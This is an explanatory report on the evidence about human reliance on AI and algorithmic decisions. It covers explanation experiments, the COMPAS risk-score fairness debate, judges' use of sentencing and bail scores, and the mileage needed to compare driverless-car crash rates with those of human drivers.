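Explanations sometimes help people reject bad advice. In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with a simulated AI that proposed an exit. When a maze was hard, showing people the proposed route made them follow wrong advice less often, because checking a route takes much less effort than finding one. Explanations that were harder to check helped less. People also followed wrong advice less often when a correct answer paid more. The researchers concluded that people weigh the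 effort of checking against what they stand to gain.

Much of the later evidence fits this account. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured whether people followed correct advice and rejected incorrect advice. Explanations that listed the important inputs or showed similar past cases generally had no effect on this. Offering a second opinion helped, as did making people commit to their own answer before seeing the model's (cognitive forcing). The review is a limited guide to courts because 20 of the experiments used people without relevant expertise and seven used a simulated AI.

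People can also check a model's advice against the evidence behind it. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people eight factual claims, such as that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. A language model had judged each claim true or false, and half of its verdicts were wrong. Participants could open the two documents the model had based each verdict on, then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

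One group saw only the model's verdict and its certainty as a percentage. Another also read why the model had reached its verdict, and a third read why it was more or less certain.

| | Verdict and certainty only | With reasons for the verdict | With reasons for the certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 73% | 76% | 71% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 36% | 39% | 32% |
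| Share of participants who opened every document | 83% | 57% | 55% |

The differences between the groups in the first two rows are small enough to be due to chance. People rejected most of the wrong verdicts whether or not they had an explanation, and many said they had relied on the documents. Those who read explanations opened fewer documents, which could be dangerous where an explanation misreports its source. Over-reliance did not measurably increase here, although an experiment of this size could miss a small effect.

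Every group had access to the documents, so the experiment can't measure how much the documents reduced over-reliance. It does suggest that placing them next to the verdict gets people to read them. In the earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, where people had to follow a link to another page, only 10–28% did.

For a judge, the equivalent would be seeing the defendant's record next to the risk score. An explanation such as "five prior arrests" would help the judge catch a clerical error, because counting the arrests in the record takes a few seconds. The judge can't check the prediction itself this way, since nobody yet knows whether the defendant will reoffend, and the experiments give little reason to expect that an explanation would help with that. The experiments also can't show how judges treat scores in real cases. Court records are better evidence for that.

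### Trust in a ruling or a refusal

A defendant may want an explanation for reasons other than catching errors. ResponseSource's November 2026 press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* reports an experiment by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. They asked 859 adults in the United Kingdom to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation.

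The researchers measured trust and the intention to appeal on seven-point scales. Cognitive trust means confidence that the process is reliable, and affective trust means emotional confidence in it.

| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Affective trust | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

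These are large changes for a few sentences of text, though people were still more inclined to appeal than not, since the midpoint of the scale is 4. The researchers think an explanation signals respect because it suggests that the court recognises people's need to understand the process and takes their concerns seriously. Feeling respected accounted for 61–72% of the link between explanations and trust. Participants rated both themselves, so the figure doesn't prove that feeling respected produced the trust. Trusting a court may also make people feel more respected by it.

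The release mentions no false explanations or wrong rulings, so the experiment can't show that the added trust was warranted. A lower intention to appeal spares the defendant a hopeless case if the ruling is right, but leaves an injustice in place if it is wrong. A court could use polite explanations to reduce appeals even when its rulings are wrong.

Other experiments on how people judge AI decisions have the same limitation. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* that people considered AI judges less fair than human ones, but the gap narrowed when the AI's decisions were easier to interpret. Pfeuffer varied both the transparency of an AI system that allocated resources and whether its decision favoured the participant. Among 929 people, a favourable decision was the strongest predictor of trust and perceived fairness. Whether people got the decision they wanted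 is a poor reason to trust or distrust a system.

A British experiment on credit did include wrong decisions. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 adults to imagine applying for credit and to accept or challenge an algorithm's decision. Each person saw five decisions: one correct approval, one correct refusal and three wrong refusals. In one wrong refusal, the algorithm's data included a debt collection that the applicant had never had. In another, the algorithm used only debt collections and left out an income of £180,000. In the third, it left out relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

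All participants saw the applicant's profile, but they received different explanations. The first listed all the data available to the algorithm. The second showed only the inputs the algorithm considered, with their importance. The third combined features of the first two, and the fourth added the exact rule the algorithm followed.

| | All available data | Inputs and their importance | Combination | Combination plus rule |
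|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the correct refusal | 94% | 95% | 93% | 93% |
| Challenged the refusal based on false data | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Challenged the refusal based on one input | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Challenged the refusal that ignored relevant facts | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| Felt confident about challenging wrong decisions | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |

People who learned more about the algorithm's reasoning felt more confident, but were less likely to challenge a refusal when the reasoning was bad. Belton and colleagues suggest that being told a rule leads people to check whether the algorithm followed it, when they should also ask whether the rule is good. The explanations didn't make people less likely to challenge a refusal based on false data, because an applicant could compare the two entries directly.

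Every group received some kind of explanation, so the results don't show whether having one is better than having none. The researchers also used a simplified model of missed payments to decide which refusals were wrong, and a real lender might defend some of those refusals. Even so, they found a problem that they would have missed by only asking people to rate their trust. A defendant who receives the formula behind a risk score may confirm that the arithmetic is correct and give up, although the best objection is that the formula leaves out ten years without an arrest.

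### Passengers and a car's explanations

Passengers can often check a driverless car's explanations by looking out of the window. In 2024 Robert Kaufman and colleagues reported a simulated driving study with 232 people, in which the car's explanations of its actions were sometimes wrong. Wrong explanations made people less comfortable relying on the car and less confident in its ability to drive, even though it drove in the same way. The effect was stronger when the error was more serious or the situation more dangerous.

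Whether that loss of trust was warranted depends on the source of the error. If a car's explanation is that it is stopping for a cyclist when there is only a mailbox, its perception may be faulty and the passenger has reason to worry. But a separate system may have produced the explanation, and then the mistake is only weak evidence about the driving. In several of the research models that generate explanations, the explanation is only loosely connected to the planned path. The study also kept the driving constant, so it doesn't show whether accurate explanations would make passengers overlook dangerous driving.

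Daniel Omeiza and colleagues also varied the accuracy of the car's perception. They put 39 people in a driving simulator with specific or vague explanations. Specific explanations made passengers feel safer when the car perceived its surroundings well, and more anxious when the explanations revealed that it didn't. A vague explanation such as "stopping for an obstacle" can be true even if the car has mistaken one object for another, so it doesn't alert passengers to the mistake. The study was small, though, and it's unclear what a worried passenger in a real driverless taxi could do apart from asking it to stop.

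### How to measure warranted trust

Everett, Claessens and colleagues, in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, distinguish between a system's trustworthiness, people's trust in it and their trusting behaviour. An experiment can show that trust is warranted only if it measures how people's trust and behaviour respond to the system's trustworthiness. Experimenters therefore need cases with known answers, including some that the system gets wrong. They also need to record what people do, because people's opinions of an explanation can be a poor guide to its effect. In the beer-review task, 70% of people given explanations written by a researcher and adapted to the model's confidence found the model's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, but the group given explanations made no better decisions.

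For people who decide with a model's help, Raees and Papangelis describe two measures that require participants to answer once before they see the advice and again afterwards:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person switches to the right answer, out of those where the person was wrong at first and the model was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which a person keeps the right answer, out of those where the person was right at first and the model was wrong.

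Suppose a judge reviews 100 files. In 20 of them, the judge is wrong at first and the model is right. In another 10, the judge is right at first and the model is wrong. Without explanations, the judge switches to the right answer in 12 of the 20 and keeps the right answer in 6 of the 10, so both measures are 0.60. With explanations, the judge switches in 16 of the 20 and keeps the right answer in 4 of the 10, so the measures are 0.80 and 0.40. The judge gets two more files right with explanations, but only because the model was right more often than the judge when they disagreed. The explanations made the judge more likely to follow the model but no better at telling good advice from bad. If a later version of the model were right less often than the judge when they disagreed, the same habit would make the judge's decisions worse.

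Asking people for their own answer before they see the AI's also reduces over-reliance. Of the 22 experiments in the review, 20 used this procedure, so they may underestimate over-reliance among judges who find the score on the first page of a file. A study of sentencing should include a group that sees the score from the start.

For people affected by decisions, the simplest measure is how much more often they challenge wrong decisions than right ones. An explanation that produces warranted trust should widen this gap. In the credit experiment, 77% of people who saw all the available data challenged the wrong refusal, which was based on one input, and 6% challenged the correct one, a gap of 71 percentage points. Among people who saw the exact rule, 59% challenged the wrong refusal and 7% the correct one, a gap of 52 points.

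The Dublin experiment could be extended in the same way. Some participants would receive a correct ruling and others a wrong one, and within each group the explanation would be true, false or absent. With the same 859 participants, each of the six groups would have about 143 people. Participants would also need the case file to tell a true explanation from a plausible false one. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that unfaithful explanations may give people unjustified confidence, and the groups given false explanations would show how much. A further group could receive a courteous message with no information about the decision. If trust rose as much in that group as in the others, this would support the view that explanations work by signalling respect, but it would also mean that their content hardly mattered.

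Since people disagree about what a just sentence is, the wrong rulings should contain errors that nobody would defend, such as another person's arrests or an arithmetic mistake. For a driverless car, the error could be driving past a stopped school bus. The errors should be fairly rare. In the credit experiment, three of the five decisions were wrong and the researchers had warned participants that the algorithm could make mistakes, so people were probably more alert than they would be after months of correct decisions.

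## Court records and field trials of sentencing risk scores

The volunteers' decisions in these experiments had no legal consequences, but American courts have used risk scores on real defendants for decades. Researchers have studied the court records to find out how often the scores were wrong and what judges did with them. Much of this work concerns one product, COMPAS.

### COMPAS and what is secret about it

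COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) dates from the 1990s. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, the developers of COMPAS started from an older checklist, the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R). The company equivant, formerly Northpointe, owns the software, which gives a defendant separate scores for the risk of any new offence, a violent offence and a missed court date. Each score runs from 1 to 10, and the company labels 1–4 low, 5–7 medium and 8–10 high. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) listed nine states where judges received risk assessments of this kind at sentencing.

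COMPAS collects answers to 137 questions, some from criminal records and some from the defendant. One asks how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* explains that most of the questions assess what help a person needs, and that the risk model has only six inputs. Some inputs are subscales, which combine several answers into one number. The manual gives this outline of the violence score, where each w is a weight:

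violence score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocation and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance

The company that makes COMPAS keeps the weights secret. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) points out that the manual lists which questions feed each subscale but does not show how the answers are combined. In 2016 the company gave ProPublica, a news organisation, the basics of its formula but not the specific calculations. Agencies that use COMPAS have full access to its logic, according to the company, but defendants do not.

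Even the published outline was incomplete. Rudin and colleagues tested it on scores from Broward County, Florida. If the outline were exact, the lowest score at each age would belong to someone with no earlier arrests and no points on any subscale, and these scores would decline in a straight line with age. In the data, the lowest general scores, before conversion to the 1–10 scale, fell more slowly at older ages, by about 0.056 a year up to the age of 33, 0.032 a year from then to 50, and 0.021 a year after that. The company replied that its manual was an informal guide for practitioners, and that the details of how the company transforms the inputs were beyond the manual's scope.

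In the same exchange, the company described COMPAS as logistic regression with a few transformed inputs, which is an interpretable kind of model rather than deep learning. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude that most risk scores now in use rely on similar classical statistics. The only advanced machine-learning system they found in use was the Pennsylvania parole board's random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees.

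### ProPublica's test and the company's reply

*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how ProPublica tested COMPAS on people arrested in Broward County, where judges mainly used it to decide whom to release before trial. The reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 assessed before trial, and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. They found errors in 3.75% of a random sample of 400. They counted a person as reoffending if a new offence led to a jail booking within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing court.

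This left 7,214 people with enough follow-up. The reporters counted both medium and high scores as "higher risk" because, according to the company's guide, both interest supervising agencies more than low scores do.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Did not reoffend, but had a higher-risk rating (false positive rate) | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
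| Reoffended, but had a low rating (false negative rate) | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Had a higher-risk rating and reoffended | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica concluded from the second and third rows that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, a Black defendant was nearly twice as likely as a white one to have a higher-risk rating. Angwin and colleagues illustrated this with two defendants. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old who had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter, scored 8. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old who had shoplifted tools and had already served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, scored 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving eight years for another theft.

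equivant's *Response to ProPublica* uses the last row to reject the finding of bias, arguing that defendants rated higher-risk reoffended at about the same rate in both groups. If anything, the rate was slightly higher for Black defendants. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder from outside the company, also defends COMPAS. It uses a related test called calibration, which checks whether people with the same score reoffend at the same rate whatever their race.

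### Why both sides can be right

The two sides agreed on most of the numbers. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that if the two groups reoffend at different rates, a score that passes the company's test must usually fail ProPublica's.

Take a group of N people, of whom a share p reoffend. Let FNR, the false negative rate, be the share of reoffenders whom the score misses. The score then gives a correct high rating to pN × (1 − FNR) people. Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of high ratings that prove right. For every correct high rating there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so the number of wrong high ratings is

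pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend gives the false positive rate:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a score performs equally well in two groups of 300 people, with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 in each. In the first group, 150 people (50%) reoffend. The score correctly flags 105 of them and wrongly flags 70 of the other 150, a false positive rate of 47%. In the second group, 120 people (40%) reoffend. The score correctly flags 84 of them and wrongly flags 56 of the other 180, a false positive rate of 31%. This difference can arise even if the same formula is used for everyone and has no information about group membership.

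Both error rates can be equal across the groups only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect. Better predictions narrow the gap. If 90% of high ratings in the invented groups were correct, with the same false negative rate, the false positive rates would be 8% and 5%.

In Broward County, the difference in reoffending explained only part of the gap in false positive rates, because COMPAS also missed a far larger share of white reoffenders than of Black ones. If it had missed 28% of both groups and kept the same PPV, the white false positive rate would have been 32% instead of 23%. COMPAS could have lowered the Black rate to 23% at an unchanged PPV only by missing 62% of Black reoffenders. A court could also equalise the false positive rates by setting a higher cut-off for Black defendants, but a high rating would then mean a greater risk for a Black defendant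 than for a white one. Chouldechova also found a large imbalance at a much higher cut-off than ProPublica's, which some critics thought was too low.

The false positive rate matters to a defendant who will not reoffend, while PPV matters to a judge looking at a high rating, who can't know which defendants will reoffend. Chouldechova connects the false positive rate to punishment with an imaginary policy under which everyone with a high rating gets the longest permitted sentence and everyone else gets the shortest. If the two sentences are 24 months apart, the Broward false positive rates imply that, among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would serve about five months longer on average than white defendants. This gap arises even though the company's claim about the ratings is true. If a high rating brought drug treatment or help with finding a job, the same gap might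 count as an advantage for Black defendants.

ProPublica also reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher-risk rating in a statistical model that adjusted for age, sex, criminal history and later offending. Rudin and colleagues dispute this because the model misrepresented how COMPAS depends on age. Black defendants in American criminal data tend to be younger, so an error in modeling age can look like an effect of race. The researchers also found that a model using only age would be as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. They couldn't determine from their own reconstruction whether COMPAS depends on race indirectly, because they lacked the answers to many of its questions, including all those about work, education and drug use.

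### Arrests are an imperfect record of crime

Both sides counted arrests rather than crimes. Suppose 40 of every 100 people in each of two neighbourhoods commit an offence within two years, and the police arrest 30 of them in the first neighbourhood and 20 in the second. The records would show reoffending rates of 30% and 20%, although the true rate was 40% in both. A score that predicted arrests perfectly would have a false positive rate of zero in each neighbourhood and would pass every test described above, but it would give more people high ratings in the neighbourhood where police arrested more offenders.

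Nobody can correct for this from court data alone, because many crimes never reach the police. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore put more confidence in predictions of missed court dates, which the court itself records. The Broward data also cover only local charges, so an offence in the next county doesn't count, and the two-year follow-up period starts at the assessment even if the person then spends months in jail.

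Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the reporters had mistakenly applied the two-year sample's cut-off only to people who did not reoffend, and so kept too many reoffenders. This inflates the reoffending rate and the positive predictive value (PPV), but has little effect on the false positive rate, which depends only on people who did not reoffend. The data have nevertheless become a standard test for new fairness methods. *It's COMPASlicated* (2021) criticises this use because such datasets can contain many measurement biases and errors.

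### The case for formulas that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks courts don't need secret or complicated models to predict reoffending and so shouldn't use them. She thinks the argument over fairness measures has distracted people from this simpler problem.

Keeping the formula secret hides mistakes. Rudin and colleagues found many people in the Broward data with long criminal histories and low COMPAS scores. The low scores could be the result of typing errors or faulty calculations, or they could be correct and depend on answers to other questions. Without the formula, nobody outside the company or the agencies can tell which. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) adds that officials sometimes use the wrong score altogether. Broward County, for example, made pretrial decisions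 with a score designed for parole.

Judges also need to know the weights behind a score if they are to combine it with what they know themselves. Suppose a judge has a 20-year-old defendant with a score of 8 and regards youth as a reason for caution. If the judge doesn't know how much the defendant's age has already added to the score, they may count it twice. And if the defendant has just completed a drug treatment programme, the judge can't tell how many points that ought to take off.

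The argument would be weaker if secret formulas predicted better. Rudin and colleagues give an example of a readable alternative, which software called CORELS produced from data. It predicts a new arrest for anyone who meets at least one of three conditions:

- The person is male and aged 19 or 20.
- The person is aged 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences.
- The person has more than three prior offences.

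Rudin and colleagues don't recommend this rule, but they say that even powerful machine-learning tools do no better than very simple rules like it. Its faults are easy to find. For example, a 20-year-old man with no record gets a prediction of arrest purely because of his age and sex, and his lawyer could object to that at once.

A 2018 study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid made the comparison famous. It found that COMPAS was about 65% accurate, no better than a predictor with only two variables or untrained volunteers, as Route Fifty's *Study* (2018) reported. The company equivant objected that the researchers had probably developed and tested the two-variable rule on the same data, which makes a rule look more accurate than it is. That can matter a great deal for a model with hundreds of inputs, but a two-variable rule has little room to fit the quirks of thousands of records, and other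 researchers have found similar results on other data. equivant also took the equal accuracy as confirmation that COMPAS works, which is compatible with Rudin's point that a free formula would work as well.

In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment with 645 volunteers and varied its conditions. On the original task, the volunteers were right 64% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS and 68% for a logistic regression that used five facts about each person. But the volunteers were told after each case whether they were right, and nearly half the people they judged had reoffended. On violent crime, which only 11% went on to commit, volunteers without this feedback were right 60% of the time, compared with 89% for both COMPAS and the regression.

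A rule that predicts nobody will commit a violent crime would score the same 89%, so Lin and colleagues also tested how well each method ranked people by risk. In one set of records, 9% of people had returned to prison. The half that volunteers rated riskiest included 58% of those who returned, compared with 74% for the LSI-R and 80% for a new logistic regression. The researchers had fitted the regression to data from the same place, which gave it an advantage over a product designed for use anywhere. A county with its own records could also fit a regression to them.

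These results support using a readable formula instead of COMPAS and suggest that a formula can do better than a person's unaided impression. Still, none of the scores is very accurate. Reviews of six pretrial scores found that they ranked a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender between 64% and 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In Broward County, only 20% of the people COMPAS predicted would commit a violent crime did so.

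Rudin's argument may not carry over to driving. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that complex models gain most from data such as images, sound and text, where the useful patterns involve many inputs at once. A risk score uses a handful of inputs, such as age and prior arrests, each meaningful on its own. The heart-attack survey, on which a readable model nearly matched the best alternative, had similar inputs. No such result exists for recognising a child in a camera frame, because a single pixel means almost nothing by itself. A court tool that read whole case files would be more like the car's software than like COMPAS in this respect, and someone would have to compare it with a readable formula before relying on Rudin's conclusion.

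### What judges do with the scores

A score can only improve sentencing if it leads judges to make better decisions. Simulations suggest there is room for improvement. In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges' bail decisions with those of a machine-learning model. The court had assigned cases to judges at random, and some judges were much more lenient than others, so the researchers could use outcomes from lenient judges to estimate what people jailed by stricter judges would have done if released. They estimated that following the model could reduce crime, mostly missed court dates, by up to 24.7%, or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%. Judges had released people with a 75% risk almost as often as people with a 48% risk.

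Risk scores have had much smaller effects in real courts. Virginia introduced one for sentencing in 2003 to identify low-risk people who could avoid prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response, but they detected no gain in public safety and no fall in imprisonment. Judges often departed from the recommendations. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's account of the study, age, marital status and employment predicted more lenient departures, while Black defendants received longer sentences than the recommendations implied.

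Some of these departures may reflect aims other than preventing crime. Youth raises a risk score, but a judge may think a young person is less to blame. That explanation doesn't work for race. The score's influence also declined over time, whereas it would have grown if judges were increasingly deferring to it.

Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly. The simulation assumes that people in prison would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score. If judges had imprisoned people who were more dangerous in ways the score didn't measure, the true increase in reoffending would be larger.

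Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran the first randomised trial of a risk score with real judges, in Dane County, Wisconsin. The trial used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a pretrial score with nine factors and whole-number weights. Judges received the score in randomly selected cases and decided the others without it. They could release a defendant on a signature or require a small or large cash bond. The trial is stronger evidence than the Virginia study because, apart from whether the judge received the score, the two sets of cases should differ only by chance.

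Across 1,891 cases, giving judges the score made no significant difference to either kind of error about who would reoffend. The result was the same for men and women and across racial groups. Judges who received the PSA followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but this doesn't measure its influence, since they would have agreed with it in many cases without seeing it. A trial of this size could miss a small effect, though probably not one as large as in Kleinberg's simulation.

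Following the PSA more closely might not have helped. In a later analysis of the trial, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the PSA's recommendations with the decisions judges made alone. They found that the PSA made more errors and would have imposed unnecessary cash bonds more often. The Kleinberg simulation used a much more complex model in a different place, so neither result refutes the other. But a court can't assume that its own risk score performs as well as the best model in a research paper.

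Interviews in Pennsylvania suggest why judges ignore scores. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) draws on interviews with 23 judges and other court officials about the state's sentencing score, and reports that judges overwhelmingly disregarded it. They called it "useless", "boring" and "a waste of time". These are the judges' own accounts, and a judge could be influenced by a number without noticing, but the Virginia and Dane County results are consistent with what they said.

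Judges are sometimes right to override a score. Victoria Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges who used a risk score in bail decisions, and found that some did better than its recommendations. These judges seemed to make good use of facts the score left out, such as aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct. A court could compare judges' overrides with later outcomes and tell them which of their reasons were sound.

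A wider review of 22 studies found that the odds of imprisonment were 37% lower and the odds of reoffending 15% lower where courts had adopted risk assessment. However, the review rated more than half of the studies as being at serious risk of bias and called the evidence weak. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the effects have been modest at most, and see no sign of the over-reliance that many lawyers fear. Judges have a case file, a hearing and years of experience, whereas the laboratory volunteers who followed wrong advice had little else to rely on. A few judges could still follow the score every time without noticeably changing the average, and the defendants who came before them would not benefit from other judges' scepticism.

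### An accurate tool that public defenders ignored

Judges might resist a score because it limits their discretion, but defence lawyers don't have that reason to resist a tool that works for them. Abrams, Collopy and colleagues, including Megan Stevenson of the Virginia study, gave public defenders software that predicted a client's likely sentence (*Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, 2026). A lawyer could use the prediction to advise a client on whether to accept a plea deal. The lawyers had expressed strong interest beforehand, and in tests the software predicted sentences more accurately than they did.

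The lawyers used the software so little that the researchers could not measure its effect on sentences. Abrams and colleagues interviewed the lawyers and gave them a prediction quiz to find out why. Some were reluctant to change their routine for a benefit they doubted. Others distrusted the software because it lacked information they had about the case, although it predicted better than they did even without that information. The software's design also raised difficult ethical questions, which made some lawyers less willing to trust and use it.

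A lawyer who knows that a client has just lost a child has a fair reason to adjust a software prediction made without that information, but not to ignore the prediction altogether if the software is more accurate over many cases. The lawyers in the experiment therefore trusted the software less than the evidence justified, although it was new and they had not yet seen it succeed in their own cases. The experiment also suggests that publishing an accuracy figure, even a good one, won't be enough to make professionals rely on a system.

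### Where newer AI is entering sentencing

So far the newer kinds of AI have mostly reached American sentencing indirectly. *Critical Case Studies* (Roberts, 2026) introduces three case studies published in September 2026 by a task force of the Council on Criminal Justice, an American policy organisation. They cover software that drafts police reports from body-camera audio, public defenders' use of general-purpose AI for research, drafting and reviewing evidence, and tools that classify people in state prisons. None of these tools recommends a sentence. But a police report can become part of the file a judge reads, so a mistake in an AI draft could affect a sentence even if no risk score is used.

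In December 2025, South Korea's Supreme Court adopted a staged Judicial AI Roadmap. Its tasks include improving the sentencing system and assessing the risk of reoffending (Choi and Oh, *Governing adjudication with AI*, 2026). In February 2026, the court began testing a generative AI system that helps judges and staff find and review precedents, statutes and other legal material (Financial News, *"AI to Assist Judges"... Court Pilots AI Trial Support System*, 2026). MLex's *AI may be used to support trial sentencing, South Korea panel advises* reports that an advisory panel has recommended gradually introducing AI to support criminal trials and sentencing, provided the technology passes verification.

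Choi and Oh reviewed Korean research on predicting court judgments and found that lawyers and engineers had worked almost entirely separately. No study had authors from both professions, and none of the legal work evaluated a Korean model. They also note that a Korean criminal case involves separate decisions about guilt, the applicable provision and the sentence. A model that predicts the number of years directly from the facts combines all three, so a defendant couldn't tell whether a long predicted sentence came from the choice of provision or from the assessment of the offence.

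The choice of what to predict also affects how a model can be checked. Researchers can compare a reoffending score with later arrests, though arrests are an imperfect measure. They can compare a model trained on past sentences only with what judges did, and if judges have punished one group more harshly, an accurate model will predict that they'll do so again. Such a model could still help expose inconsistency in judges' decisions. In Kleinberg's bail study, a model trained to imitate the judges did better at reducing crime than the judges, apparently because it kept their general approach and dropped some of their erratic decisions.

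Choi and Oh want courts to build interpretable baseline models, with explanations from tools such as SHAP and LIME, before deploying anything. The baseline is the more useful safeguard because those explanations can vary widely with the reference person and the settings. If a language model given the entire file predicts no better than a formula with six inputs, the court can use the formula.

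## Crash rates of driverless cars compared with human drivers

A simple formula can't drive a car, so a city that allows driverless taxis has to rely on neural networks it can't interpret, but it can still count their crashes. If a fleet crashes much less often than human drivers do on the same streets, over enough miles, the city has good evidence that the cars are safer, even if nobody can explain their individual decisions. How many miles are enough depends mainly on how rare the outcome is.

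### How many miles a claim takes

In 2013 the United States had 1.09 road deaths for every 100 million miles driven. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, calculates how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show that they are no worse. If F is the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. With F at 1.09 in 100 million, this chance falls to 5% at

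n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet with a death rate above 1.09 would have less than a 5% chance of driving that far without a death, so a fleet that does so has met the standard with 95% confidence. (The shortcut used for the school buses, 3 divided by the number of trials, gives the same answer.) A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

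A city may want to know more than whether driverless cars are at least as safe as human drivers, but the test distance required then grows quickly. Kalra and Paddock compared three outcomes, using human rates of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

| What the miles should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Injuries | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no worse than the human one, if the outcome never happens | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
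| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than the human one, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row allows a 20% chance of missing the improvement. A bigger improvement takes fewer miles to detect. By the same formula, cars with half the death rate of human drivers would need about 1.1 billion miles.

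### Deaths in crashes involving Waymo's cars

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reported in September 2026 that its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. Even with no deaths, that distance would have fallen slightly short of the 275-million-mile threshold, and people have died in crashes involving these cars.

Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* describes a January 2025 crash in San Francisco in which a speeding SUV hit cars waiting at a red light, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. In September 2025, a motorcyclist died in Tempe, Arizona, after running into the back of a Waymo, according to Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault*. Neither crash seems to have been the Waymo's fault, but the human death rate includes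 deaths regardless of fault, so leaving these two out would bias the comparison in Waymo's favor. A later death in Dallas, covered in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026), happened after June and outside the five cities in Waymo's count.

Each death raises the distance required by the RAND standard, to about 435 million miles with one death and about 578 million with two. With two deaths in 271.3 million miles, Waymo hasn't met that standard. Its rate of 0.74 deaths per 100 million miles is below the human rate of 1.09, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as 2.3.

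That standard puts Waymo at a disadvantage, though. The national figure counts deaths, so a six-car pileup that kills one person adds only one to it, while Waymo's record includes every fatal crash involving one of its cars. A fairer comparison would count each human driver involved in a fatal crash. On the surface streets of four of Waymo's cities, human drivers had 4,895 such involvements over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles.

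At that rate, human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over Waymo's mileage. A fleet exactly as dangerous as those drivers would have had two or fewer about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. One more fatal crash would raise this to 15%. The evidence on deaths is therefore encouraging but thin, and Waymo agrees that it has not driven far enough to draw a conclusion. It reports deaths together with serious injuries, and its figures for that combined category imply three crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

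### The Insurance Institute's count

Ordinary crashes are common enough to give a clearer answer, but companies and people report them differently. Until 2025, federal rules required companies to report even trivial contact, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. Human drivers don't report around half of all crashes and a third of those that cause injury, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

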